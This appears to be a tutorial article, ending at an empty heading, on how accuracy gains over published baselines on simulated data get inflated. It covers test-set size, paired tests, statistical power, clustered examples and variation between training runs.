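# Comparing a new learning method with a published baseline on simulated data: how accuracy gains are inflated and what a fair test requires

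## What does it mean to beat a published baseline on simulated data?

In machine learning and statistics, a learning method is a procedure that uses examples with known answers to produce a model, a rule that predicts the answers for new examples. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with a baseline, an existing method for the same job. Many don't run the baseline themselves but copy its published score, the accuracy (share of examples it gets right) reported in an earlier paper. The examples often come from a simulator, a program that generates artificial data according to rules the researchers wrote. If the new method's accuracy is higher than the published score, the researchers report that it beats the baseline.

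According to Liao, Taori and colleagues in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), researchers have compared methods on common test data as a standard way to judge them since the 1980s, when a public dataset repository and challenges sponsored by US government agencies popularised the practice. They drew on 107 surveys of subfields from computer vision to recommender systems and found the same evaluation failures recurring across them.

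Researchers often copy comparison scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on large language models. The developers had taken some or all comparison scores from other reports in 22 cases, and had rerun the rival models under one setup in 8. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audited papers built on SMOTE, a 2002 technique that adds artificial examples of a rare class to the training data. In one case, six columns of results match another group's figures exactly on all nine shared datasets, with no mention of the copying. Reusing a score saves computing, and sometimes nobody outside the original team can run the rival model, but the two scores being compared may then come from different experiments.

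### How such a study runs

A comparison on simulated data starts with a generator, the program or probability model that produces the dataset (statisticians call it a data-generating mechanism). One example is *make_classification*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It places clusters of points around the corners of a cube, which may have many more than three dimensions, assigns the same number of clusters to each class, and can add features that carry no information. The task is to predict a point's class from its features. Researchers can make the task easier by moving the clusters apart, or harder by raising the fraction of examples whose class the program assigns at random. They can also set the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, so that they can reproduce a dataset with the same settings or change the seed to draw a new one from the same generator.

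The researchers then split the examples into training, validation and test sets. They train the method on the training set and use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the number of trees in a random forest. They use the test set only to measure accuracy at the end. Lones (2021) explains in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* that if researchers keep returning to the test set while choosing between models, it becomes part of the training process and its score is no longer an independent guide to performance on new data.

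Training often has its own random seed. A neural network usually starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different model from the same data. After choosing the settings, the researchers train the new method, measure the percentage of test examples it gets right and compare that with the published score.

### What one row of a table can claim

Suppose a results table lists 89.0% accuracy for the baseline and 92.0% for the new method. The narrowest interpretation is that the new method's trained model scored higher than the baseline's on these examples. A broader one is that the new training procedure tends to produce more accurate models than the old one on data from this generator. The broadest is that the new method is better in general, even on problems nobody has tried yet.

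*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses two products to illustrate the difference between a model and a learning procedure. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one trained model into it, so it wants the most accurate model it can find. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns to filter each customer's junk mail ships the learning procedure itself. The procedure produces a different model for every customer, so the company needs to know how well it performs across many training sets. Researchers who publish a new learning method are in the same position as the e-mail company, because they expect other people to train the method on other data.

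Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In terms of accuracy, it runs as follows. A model's accuracy is the probability that it labels a fresh example correctly, with the model held fixed. A procedure's accuracy is an average over all the models it might have produced:

accuracy of the procedure = average, over training sets of size *n* and random seeds, of the accuracy of the trained model

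One training run gives a single draw from that collection. A large test set can measure that one model's accuracy precisely, but the average over the collection remains uncertain. Luo and Barber proved that any test that runs a procedure without analysing its inner workings has little power to judge the procedure's accuracy unless the available data are many times larger than *n*. This requirement is often impossible to meet with real data, but a generator can meet it given enough computing time, though the time needed can still be prohibitive for a method that takes weeks to train.

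A claim that a method is better in general needs results from many different problems. Dietterich called the question of whether one method is better than another in general "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Liao and colleagues explain why results on one problem are not enough by separating a learning problem, which is one dataset with one measure of success, from a task such as image classification, which many datasets can represent. A test score measures performance on the learning problem. Under suitable conditions it can support conclusions about which models, and even which algorithms, make fewer errors on that problem, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that broader conclusions need further conditions.

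Averaging over several datasets does not settle which method is better either. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper on claims to the state of the art, analysed ten public benchmarks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one property that readers commonly assume, such as a lead large enough to matter, a lead across most tasks, or a lead that remains when a dataset is removed.

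*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) offers a stricter scale, a ladder of scientific claims. The lowest claim is that a method's outputs obtained a stated score. The next is that the method outperformed named baselines under matched conditions. Above these are the claims that the proposed idea caused the gain, that the gain holds on other data, and that it advances the real task. A row that pairs a new result with a published score may support only the lowest claim. The new model did obtain its 92.0%, but if nobody ran the baseline on the same examples, the conditions do not match, and even the narrow claim about the two trained models lacks support.

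### What simulation changes

*Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (Sauer, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes two advantages of simulated data over real data. Researchers know the process that generated the data because they specified it, and they can produce as many datasets as their computers allow.

Real prediction datasets also come with observed answers, so for comparisons of accuracy, the main thing a generator can add is knowledge of the highest accuracy any method could expect to reach, which is unknown for most real datasets. For example, suppose *make_classification* generates two equally common classes with clusters that do not overlap, and assigns the class at random for 10% of the examples. About half of those examples keep their proper class by chance, so no method can expect to get more than 95% right on fresh data. A rise from 89% to 92% then closes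 half the gap to that maximum.

*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2018) lists as one benefit of simulation that researchers can generate enough data to study variability and draw statistically valid conclusions. Researchers who test on only 200 simulated examples could usually have generated more.

The drawback of simulated data is that someone has to choose the generator, often the same people who propose the new method. Sauer and colleagues call full control over the data "something of a mixed blessing", because the choice of generator can strongly influence which method performs best. Some researchers give up part of that control by using semi-synthetic data, which combine real inputs with simulated outcomes.

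Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, describe the arrangement as a conflict of interest. Other researchers expect the developers of a new statistical method to show that it outperforms its rivals, and the developers devise the data on which it has to do so. They also know their own method better than the others, so they may run a rival badly without meaning to. (Their remedy is a shared benchmark that separates the writing of generators from the proposing of methods.)

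In a comment printed alongside Breiman (2001), an essay on two cultures of statistical modelling, the statistician Bradley Efron gave as a first rule that new methods always look better than old ones. Efron explained that "it is very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison". Researchers can cheat inadvertently, Efron wrote, by picking favourable examples or by putting less work into "the dull old standard" than into "the exciting new challenger".

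Intharah and colleagues collected 1,395 comparisons with a clear winner from 29 papers that tested a new method against SMOTE. The new method won 79.0% of them, but this is weak evidence by itself, since people seldom publish a method that does worse than the old one. The new methods won 75.3% of the comparisons on data that the authors had modified or generated, and 80.1% on original data, so these results don't suggest that authors win mainly by tampering with data. The analysis was exploratory, however, and it counted wins without regard to their size. It also concerned scores for both methods printed in the same table, but when one score comes from modified data and the other from an old paper about the original data, a change in difficulty can affect only one of the scores.

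### An example, and the parts of its gap

In a hypothetical study, researchers modify a simulated dataset from an earlier paper, train their new method on it once, and test the resulting model on 200 examples. The model gets 184 right, or 92.0%. The baseline's published score on the original dataset is 89.0%, or 178 of 200. The researchers report an improvement of 3 percentage points, a difference of six correct answers.

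Lones warns against almost the same inference, using a published 94% and a new 95%. Different datasets can account for even large differences between two such figures, and a comparison is also unfair if the researchers tuned one model and left the other on its default settings. These causes and several others can act at once, and their effects add up:

observed gap (3.0 points) = real advantage + dataset change + unequal tuning or faulty running of the baseline + sampling noise + selection

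We can define each part of the gain by starting from the published score and changing one thing at a time. That score comes from one version of the baseline, run with the settings the earlier researchers happened to choose. Bartoš and colleagues point out that "method" can mean a general procedure, a piece of software that implements it, or that software with particular hyperparameters. A published score belongs to the last of these. Suppose someone ran the baseline correctly on the original data, with the same tuning budget as the new method (the same number of settings tried, or the same amount of computing used). Any rise in the baseline's average accuracy would be the part of the gain due to unequal tuning or errors in running the baseline.

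Moving the well-run baseline to the modified data may raise or lower its average accuracy, and that difference is the effect of the dataset change. The baseline is then replaced with the new method on the same modified data, again averaging over many training sets and seeds. The resulting gain in average accuracy is the new method's real advantage on the modified data. It could be smaller on the original data if the modification happens to suit the new method.

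These steps connect averages, but the study has only two scores, each from a limited number of test examples and training runs. Those limits create chance differences between the scores, called sampling noise, which would favour each side equally over many studies. But if the authors tried several seeds, datasets or measures of success and reported the most flattering, this selection means that the reported chance errors tend to favour the new method.

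Only the real advantage is evidence for the new method, and it can differ widely from the reported 3 points. Suppose noise and selection are both zero, the modified data are 2.0 points easier for the baseline, and equal tuning would raise the baseline's accuracy by another 1.5 points. The real advantage is then 3.0 − 2.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, so the new method is slightly worse than the baseline. The reported gain can also be too small. If the modified data were instead 2.0 points harder and the baseline were already so well tuned that equal tuning would add nothing, the real advantage would be 5.0 points.

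One observed difference can't determine five unknown quantities, so each needs separate evidence. The following sections estimate them, beginning with the noise from testing on only 200 examples.

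## How large must the test set be?

At accuracies near 90%, a test set of 200 examples is too small to establish a gap of 3 points. In the running example, the new method's model got 184 examples right and the baseline's got 178. Two equally accurate models, each tested on its own set of 200, would differ by six or more correct answers about a third of the time, just because of which examples happened to be in each set.

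### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model labels each new example correctly with probability *p*, and we score every test example 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has an average of *p* and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of *p*(1 − *p*). If the *n* test examples are independent, the variance of their average is *n* times smaller. The standard error is the square root of that smaller variance. It measures the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

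standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Researchers substitute the measured accuracy for *p*, which is unknown. This gives a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/200) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points, for the new method and 2.2 points for the baseline. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this formula to tests of language models by imagining that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. With simulated data, the generator defines the population, and researchers actually draw from it at random.

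If the two test sets are independent, the variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.9² + 2.2²) = 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap, from −2.7 to 8.7 points. (A valid method for computing such intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.) The data are therefore compatible with the baseline being 2 points better or the new method being 8 points better. Even this wide interval reflects only the chance selection of test examples, not the variation between training runs.

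The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of independent scores approach as their number grows, according to the central limit theorem (CLT). The approximation is poor for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each accuracy, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test results thousands of times, also fell short. If a model gets every question right, even on a test of only ten, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model never makes mistakes.

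Two other intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size. The Wilson interval contains each possible accuracy *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, with the standard error calculated from that *p*. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all accuracies as equally likely before the test and updating on the results. For 184 correct answers out of 200, both run from 87.4% to 95.0%, while the usual formula gives 88.2% to 95.8%. At this size, the choice of formula moves each end by less than a point, which matters much less than the interval's width of about 7.6 points.

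The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. If we treat the two scores in the running example as independent, the new model has about an 84% probability of being better. This is some evidence for the new model, but a reader who believed every claim with this much support would be wrong about one time in six.

### Scoring both methods on the same examples

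Researchers can get more from 200 examples by giving the same ones to both models. Many examples are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't contribute to the gap. Suppose both models are right on 171 examples and both are wrong on 9. They disagree on the other 20, of which the new model gets 13 right and the baseline 7. The totals are still 184 and 178, but the standard error of the gap now depends on the disagreement rate *d*:

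standard error of a paired gap = √((*d* − gap²)/*n*)

With *d* = 0.10, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 2.9, and the 95% interval narrows to −1.4 to 7.4 points, which still includes zero.

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for such data, and it uses only the disagreements. If the two models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 20 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7. The probability of seven heads or fewer is 0.13, and an equally uneven split in the other direction also counts, so the p-value is about 0.26. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 20 disagreements, that would take a split of at least 15 to 5, a gap of 5 points.

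The exact test is somewhat too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often several versions of the test detect a difference when there is none. The exact version did so in barely more than 3% of cases, even with 100 pairs, although its nominal limit is 5%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. This version stayed within the 5% limit in all 9,595 scenarios they considered. In the running example, it lowers the p-value from 0.26 to 0.19, which doesn't change the conclusion.

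A paired comparison requires a record of which examples each model got right, and a published score gives only the total. Suppose both models were tested on the same 200 examples, and the new model got 184 right and the baseline 178. The number of examples that only one model got right could be as low as 6 or as high as 38. If it were 6, the new model would be right on all of them, and the exact p-value would be 0.03. If it were 38, the new model would be right on 22 and the baseline on 16, and the p-value would be 0.42. Without the baseline's individual predictions, researchers therefore cannot tell whether the difference is significant.

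Without those predictions, researchers have to treat the scores as independent, which usually wastes information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired calculations of the required test size on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. For the typical pair, the unpaired calculation required 2.15 times as many questions.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

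The two methods could still differ despite a p-value of 0.26, because the experiment may have had little chance of detecting a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

To be significant, a measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a paired comparison with a small gap, the standard error is close to √(*d*/*n*), which gives:

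minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

number of examples needed ≈ 7.84 × *d*/gap²

With 200 examples and 10% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is 6.3 points, about twice the gap in the running example. If the new method really were 3 points better, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

The table shows how many examples give 80% power for a baseline with 89% accuracy.

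| True gap | Same examples, 5% disagreement | Same examples, 10% disagreement | Separate test sets (size of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 480 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 14,700 |

To use these formulas, researchers need an estimate of the disagreement rate, which they can get from the validation set before they touch the test set. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) compared validation and test results for 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both the gap between two models and their rate of agreement on the validation set had correlations of 0.99 with the test-set values. The estimate requires the baseline's predictions on the validation set, so again a published score isn't enough.

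The number of test examples also limits how small a significant gap can be. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that the exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance, so the smallest gap that can be significant is 6/*n*. For 200 examples that is 3.0 points, exactly the gap in the running example, so the result could be significant only if the baseline beat the new model on no examples. For AssistantBench, a test of AI agents with 33 tasks in that analysis, the smallest gap that can be significant is 18.2 points. The best and worst agents on it were 15.2 points apart, so no difference between any two agents could be significant.

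*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives the power of a 60-task comparison in the most favourable case, where a change to an agent fixes some failures and breaks nothing. A change that truly fixed 5% of tasks would produce a significant result 7.9% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks, which matches the formula above when the disagreement rate equals the gap.

### Why significant results from small tests are exaggerated

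Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the paired example with 200 examples, the measured gap must exceed about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3 points, every significant result in the new method's favour overstates it, and these results average about 5.7 points, nearly twice the true gap. If the true gap is 1 point, significant results overstate it more than fourfold, and about 11% of them favour the wrong method.

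Card and colleagues consider a similar case, with 500 test examples, 10% disagreement and a true gap of 2 points. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

A significant result from a small test is less impressive than readers often assume. A small test reaches significance only when the measured gain is large, so if authors publish mainly their significant results, small studies will report the largest gains even when their methods are no better. A later comparison on a larger test set will then tend to find a smaller gain, even if nobody made a mistake.

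### The test sets researchers have used

Card and colleagues were the first to measure this problem across a large part of language research. They studied GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that was then the field's main benchmark. From 14 papers they collected 119 accuracy comparisons, including 57 claims of a new best result. Most of the papers reported neither a significance test nor how often the models agreed. The researchers therefore obtained the test-set predictions of ten strong models, worked out how agreement depends on accuracy, and used this to estimate the minimum detectable effect against the best model of May 2020.

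The table gives their figures for six of the tests, in percentage points. The last column is the minimum detectable effect when the two models' scores are independent.

| Test | Examples | Average claimed gain | Detectable, paired | Detectable, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 5.38 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 2.40 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.34 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 | 1.89 |
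| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was below what the test could reliably detect. For MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the typical claimed gain was 0.63 points, but the test could reliably detect only gains of at least 1.62. In the MNLI row, the typical gain of 0.97 points was detectable with paired predictions but not with published scores alone. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all 57 claims came from comparisons with adequate power. These figures are estimates because they had to predict agreement for most of the models, but the shortfall on the smallest tests is too large for that to matter much.

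The models in that study are out of date, but the problem has continued in other fields. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical-imaging conference in 2023. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on image classification attempted a significance test. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy was 1 point. They calculated the probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. They too had to estimate how often the models agreed, because papers rarely report it, but the conclusion held for a range of plausible values.

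They also estimated that a 1-point gain needs a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. This is fewer than the 7,800 in the table of sample sizes above because they required only that an observed 1-point gain be unlikely to be false. The 80% power used in the table is a stricter standard, which requires that an experiment usually detect a true 1-point gain.

In a recent case close to the running example, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tested a procedure for choosing which eight frames of a long video to show to a model that answers questions about it. On the first 200 questions of a benchmark, the procedure beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points. The two approaches disagreed on 37 questions, 22 in the procedure's favor and 15 against, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points. On all 900 questions, the gain shrank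 to 1.2 points. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the 900. Evenly spaced frames came out ahead in 35.8% of them, so a researcher with only one such subset could have honestly reported either a gain or a loss.

### Generating a larger test set

When data are simulated, enlarging the test set usually takes little time. The *make_classification* function produces 10,000 labelled examples in seconds, and scoring a trained model on them typically takes little longer. The training set can stay the same size, so a larger test set doesn't change the problem the method has to solve.

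With 10,000 test examples, the standard error of a 92% accuracy falls from 1.9 points to 0.3. If both methods label the same examples and disagree on 10% of them, the minimum detectable effect is 0.9 points, so a real 3-point gap would be easy to detect.

*Music I Care About* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a program generates questions about pieces of music, so users can choose how many to ask. The researchers estimated that the smallest gap between models they could reliably detect was 12 points with 75 questions, 8 points with 150 and 2 points with 1,500.

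Both the new model and the baseline need the larger test set. Suppose the researchers in the running example test their own model on 10,000 examples but still compare it with a published 89.0% measured on 200. The standard error of their own score becomes very small, but that of the published score is still 2.2 points. If the new model again scores 92.0%, the interval for the gap is still −1.4 to 7.4 points. Testing the new model on even more examples would barely narrow it. Someone has to run the baseline on the new examples, or at least obtain the trained baseline model and score it on them.

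Even 10,000 examples are too few for some claims. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two language models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 0.05 level depends on which version the researcher chooses.

Very large test sets create a different problem by making tiny differences statistically significant. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, warn that such differences often come from implementation details or slightly different tuning. They recommend that researchers decide before the experiment on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and choose a sample size that can detect it. With simulated data, this decision usually sets the size of the test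 set, because the resources needed to generate data seldom limit it.

### Costly simulators

Some simulators are slow. If a model of fluid flow takes ten minutes to produce one example, 870 examples take six days on one machine and 7,800 take 54 days. Pairing is then the improvement that needs the least extra computing time, because it gets more information from examples the researchers have already generated. They can also use the sample-size formula to avoid generating more examples than they need.

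When a method's output is partly random, researchers must also choose between running it on more examples and running it several times on each. Campelo and Takahashi, who write about optimisation algorithms, explain that power depends mainly on the number of different problems, while repeated runs mostly make the result for each problem more precise. They cite earlier work showing that the best way to estimate average performance on a fixed budget is to run each algorithm once on as many problems as possible.

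That advice assumes that generating a new problem takes no longer than another run on an old one. When the simulator is slow and the model is fast, repeating runs can be a better use of time. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions and the models' answers vary between attempts. Averaging over ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps little, because it can't remove the random variation that comes from the choice of questions.

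### Examples that are not independent

The formulas so far require independent examples, which many simulators don't produce. A simulator of traffic or of a robot arm, for example, generates trajectories of hundreds of frames each. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. A test set of 10,000 frames may therefore contain far less information than 10,000 independent examples would.

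Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster contains *m* examples, and the scores of any two examples in the same cluster have correlation *r*, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision is:

effective number of examples = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 20 trajectories of 500 frames each, with a correlation of 0.1. The effective number is 10,000/50.9, or about 196, so the researchers are back where the running example started. Recording more frames from the same 20 trajectories would never raise it above 200. If the 10,000 frames came instead from 200 trajectories of 50 frames each, with the same correlation, the effective number would be about 1,700. Precision depends mainly on the number of independent runs of the simulator. (In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the differences in the two models'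 scores, which can be weaker than the correlation between the scores themselves.)

Researchers can calculate a clustered standard error without knowing the correlation in advance. It adds up how the scores within each cluster vary together. Miller did this for real models on three language tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Lin's video benchmark has three questions per video, and clustering by video raised the standard errors by at most 2%.

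Clustering can change whether a test set is large enough to distinguish two models. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The test was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps when the calculation treated every question as independent, and six when it treated each subject as a cluster.

Another remedy is to resample whole clusters when measuring uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this on a test that includes several paraphrases of each question, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. For simulated trajectories, the equivalent is to resample complete runs.

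These calculations can't make up for having very few clusters. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow for small tests, and only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept their stated coverage at every test size. Researchers with 20 trajectories should use such a model if they can't simulate more. If they can, adding a new trajectory will usually give them more information than adding any number of frames from an old one.

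## How much does the result change when training is repeated?

Even a test set of 10,000 examples measures only one trained model, while a claim about a learning method concerns its average over many training runs. As a measure of the method, a single score varies by chance in two ways, and the variances add:

variance of one score = variance between training runs + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

A larger test set reduces the error from sampling test examples but not the variation between training runs. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A score of 92.0% from one run, tested on 200 examples, then estimates the method's average accuracy with a standard error of 2.4 points. Testing on 10,000 examples reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, and testing on more hardly helps. If researchers train each of two such methods once, a 3.0-point gap has a margin of error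 of 4.2 points, even with an unlimited test set.

### Where the variation comes from

A method gives slightly different results when trained on different samples. The result for a neural network also depends on its starting weights, the order in which it processes the examples, and any random changes the program makes to the examples or the network during training. Hyperparameter search adds more variation because two searches can produce different settings. Some programs give slightly different results even when every random seed is fixed.

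Many generators also randomize part of the problem itself. The *make_classification* function, for example, randomly chooses how the features in each cluster are correlated, so a new seed changes the problem as well as the examples. To get several training sets for one problem, researchers should generate a single large dataset and split it. If their claim covers the whole family of problems, they should also vary the seed.

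### How much each source contributes

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these sources separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text implies another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained a model 200 times with different seeds, holding everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew training sets at random, with replacement, from the available examples and tested on examples they had left out. For hyperparameters, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each search method.

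Resampling the data caused the most variation. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and the order of the examples and hyperparameter search each caused about as much as starting weights. Repeating training with only the starting weights changed therefore misses most of the variation. The total variation was similar in size to the gains that successive papers had reported on the same tasks.

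Resampling the data caused the most variation, but each resampling changed the test set as well as the training set. On the three classification tasks, the spread was close to the standard error expected from the size of the test set alone, so much of this variation was test-set noise. Researchers with a simulator can easily remove that noise by generating a very large test set. Starting weights or hyperparameter search could then matter more than the training sample.

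### Why it helps to vary everything at once

The ideal way to measure a method's average accuracy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search. When Bouthillier and colleagues did this 100 times, it took 1,070 hours. Searching only once and using the chosen settings for all 100 training runs, while varying everything else, took them 21 hours.

The drawback is that all 100 runs depend on the luck of one search. They are like test examples from a single cluster, so the same formula gives the number of independent runs they are equivalent to. Here *r* is the share of the variance that comes from choices the runs have in common. If that share is one half, 100 runs are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more runs can't raise that number above two. Fixing more choices makes the scores agree more closely, but the value they agree on depends on those choices.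 Varying another source of randomness between runs lowers *r* without adding training time, because a run takes the same time whatever its seeds are.

The measurements fit this account. When only the starting weights varied, even many runs gave at most about as much information as two full repetitions. When only the data varied, they matched between 2 and 10 repetitions, and when everything except the hyperparameter search varied, between 2 and 100. The time saved therefore depends heavily on the task. Two full repetitions take about 21 hours on average, so the faster procedure saved almost no time on the task where its runs matched only two repetitions.

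### A rule based on how often the new method wins

Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed pairing each run of the new method with a run of the baseline and counting how often the new method wins. Under their rule, the new method is accepted as better if the confidence interval for its probability of winning lies entirely above 0.5 and extends above 0.75. The first condition guards against chance, and the second excludes differences too small to matter. The threshold of 0.75 separated random fluctuations from typical published improvements on the five tasks. Detecting a true probability of 0.75 with 95% power takes 29 training runs of each method.

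If both methods' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a true gap of 1.4 points gives a 0.75 probability of winning, and a true gap of 3.0 points gives 0.92. Because the rule measures the gap relative to the noise, a tiny gain can pass if both methods' scores vary very little, and a large gain can fail if they vary a lot. Researchers should therefore also report the gap in points.

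In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing one run of each method led to a false claim of improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. The proposed rule, with 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90% of real improvements, but only because the gap required to claim an improvement stayed the same however many runs were averaged. An ordinary t-test lowers the required gap as the number of runs grows.

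### Five runs of each method

Suppose the researchers in the running example train each method five times, each time on a new training set, and score every model on a test set large enough to make its noise negligible. The averages are again 92.0% and 89.0%, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap is √(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) = 0.95 points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few runs, a 95% interval uses 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.96. The gap is therefore 3.0 ± 2.2 points. The new method is probably better, but its advantage could be less than 1 point or more than 5.

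| Runs of each method | Gap with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 ± 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 ± 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |

Repeating training for only the new method is much less useful than repeating it for both. If the published 89.0% came from one training run and 200 test examples, its standard error as an estimate of the baseline method's accuracy is about 2.7 points. Even if the researchers trained their own method a thousand times, the difference in accuracy between the two methods would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points.

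The standard deviation of 1.5 points is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained language models to write code, using three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three question-answering methods with five seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Retraining changes which questions a model gets right, and on a small test these changes don't average out.

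Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a much larger spread when they trained a language model to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They ran one configuration three times and changed only the seed, which set some starting weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written. The one accuracy effect they still trusted was a 6.9-point difference between recipes, which they found by comparing 15 separately trained models.

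Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is right, detecting a 3.2-point difference with 90% power takes about 40 runs per configuration. Two of their scores were almost equal and the third was far lower, which suggests that training occasionally fails. An average can hide this, so every score is worth reporting.

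Test episodes that follow the same training run are also not independent of each other. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) therefore averages the three test episodes at the end of each run of a method in a simulated environment, then calculates the uncertainty from the 10 run averages.

### Testing the same model again

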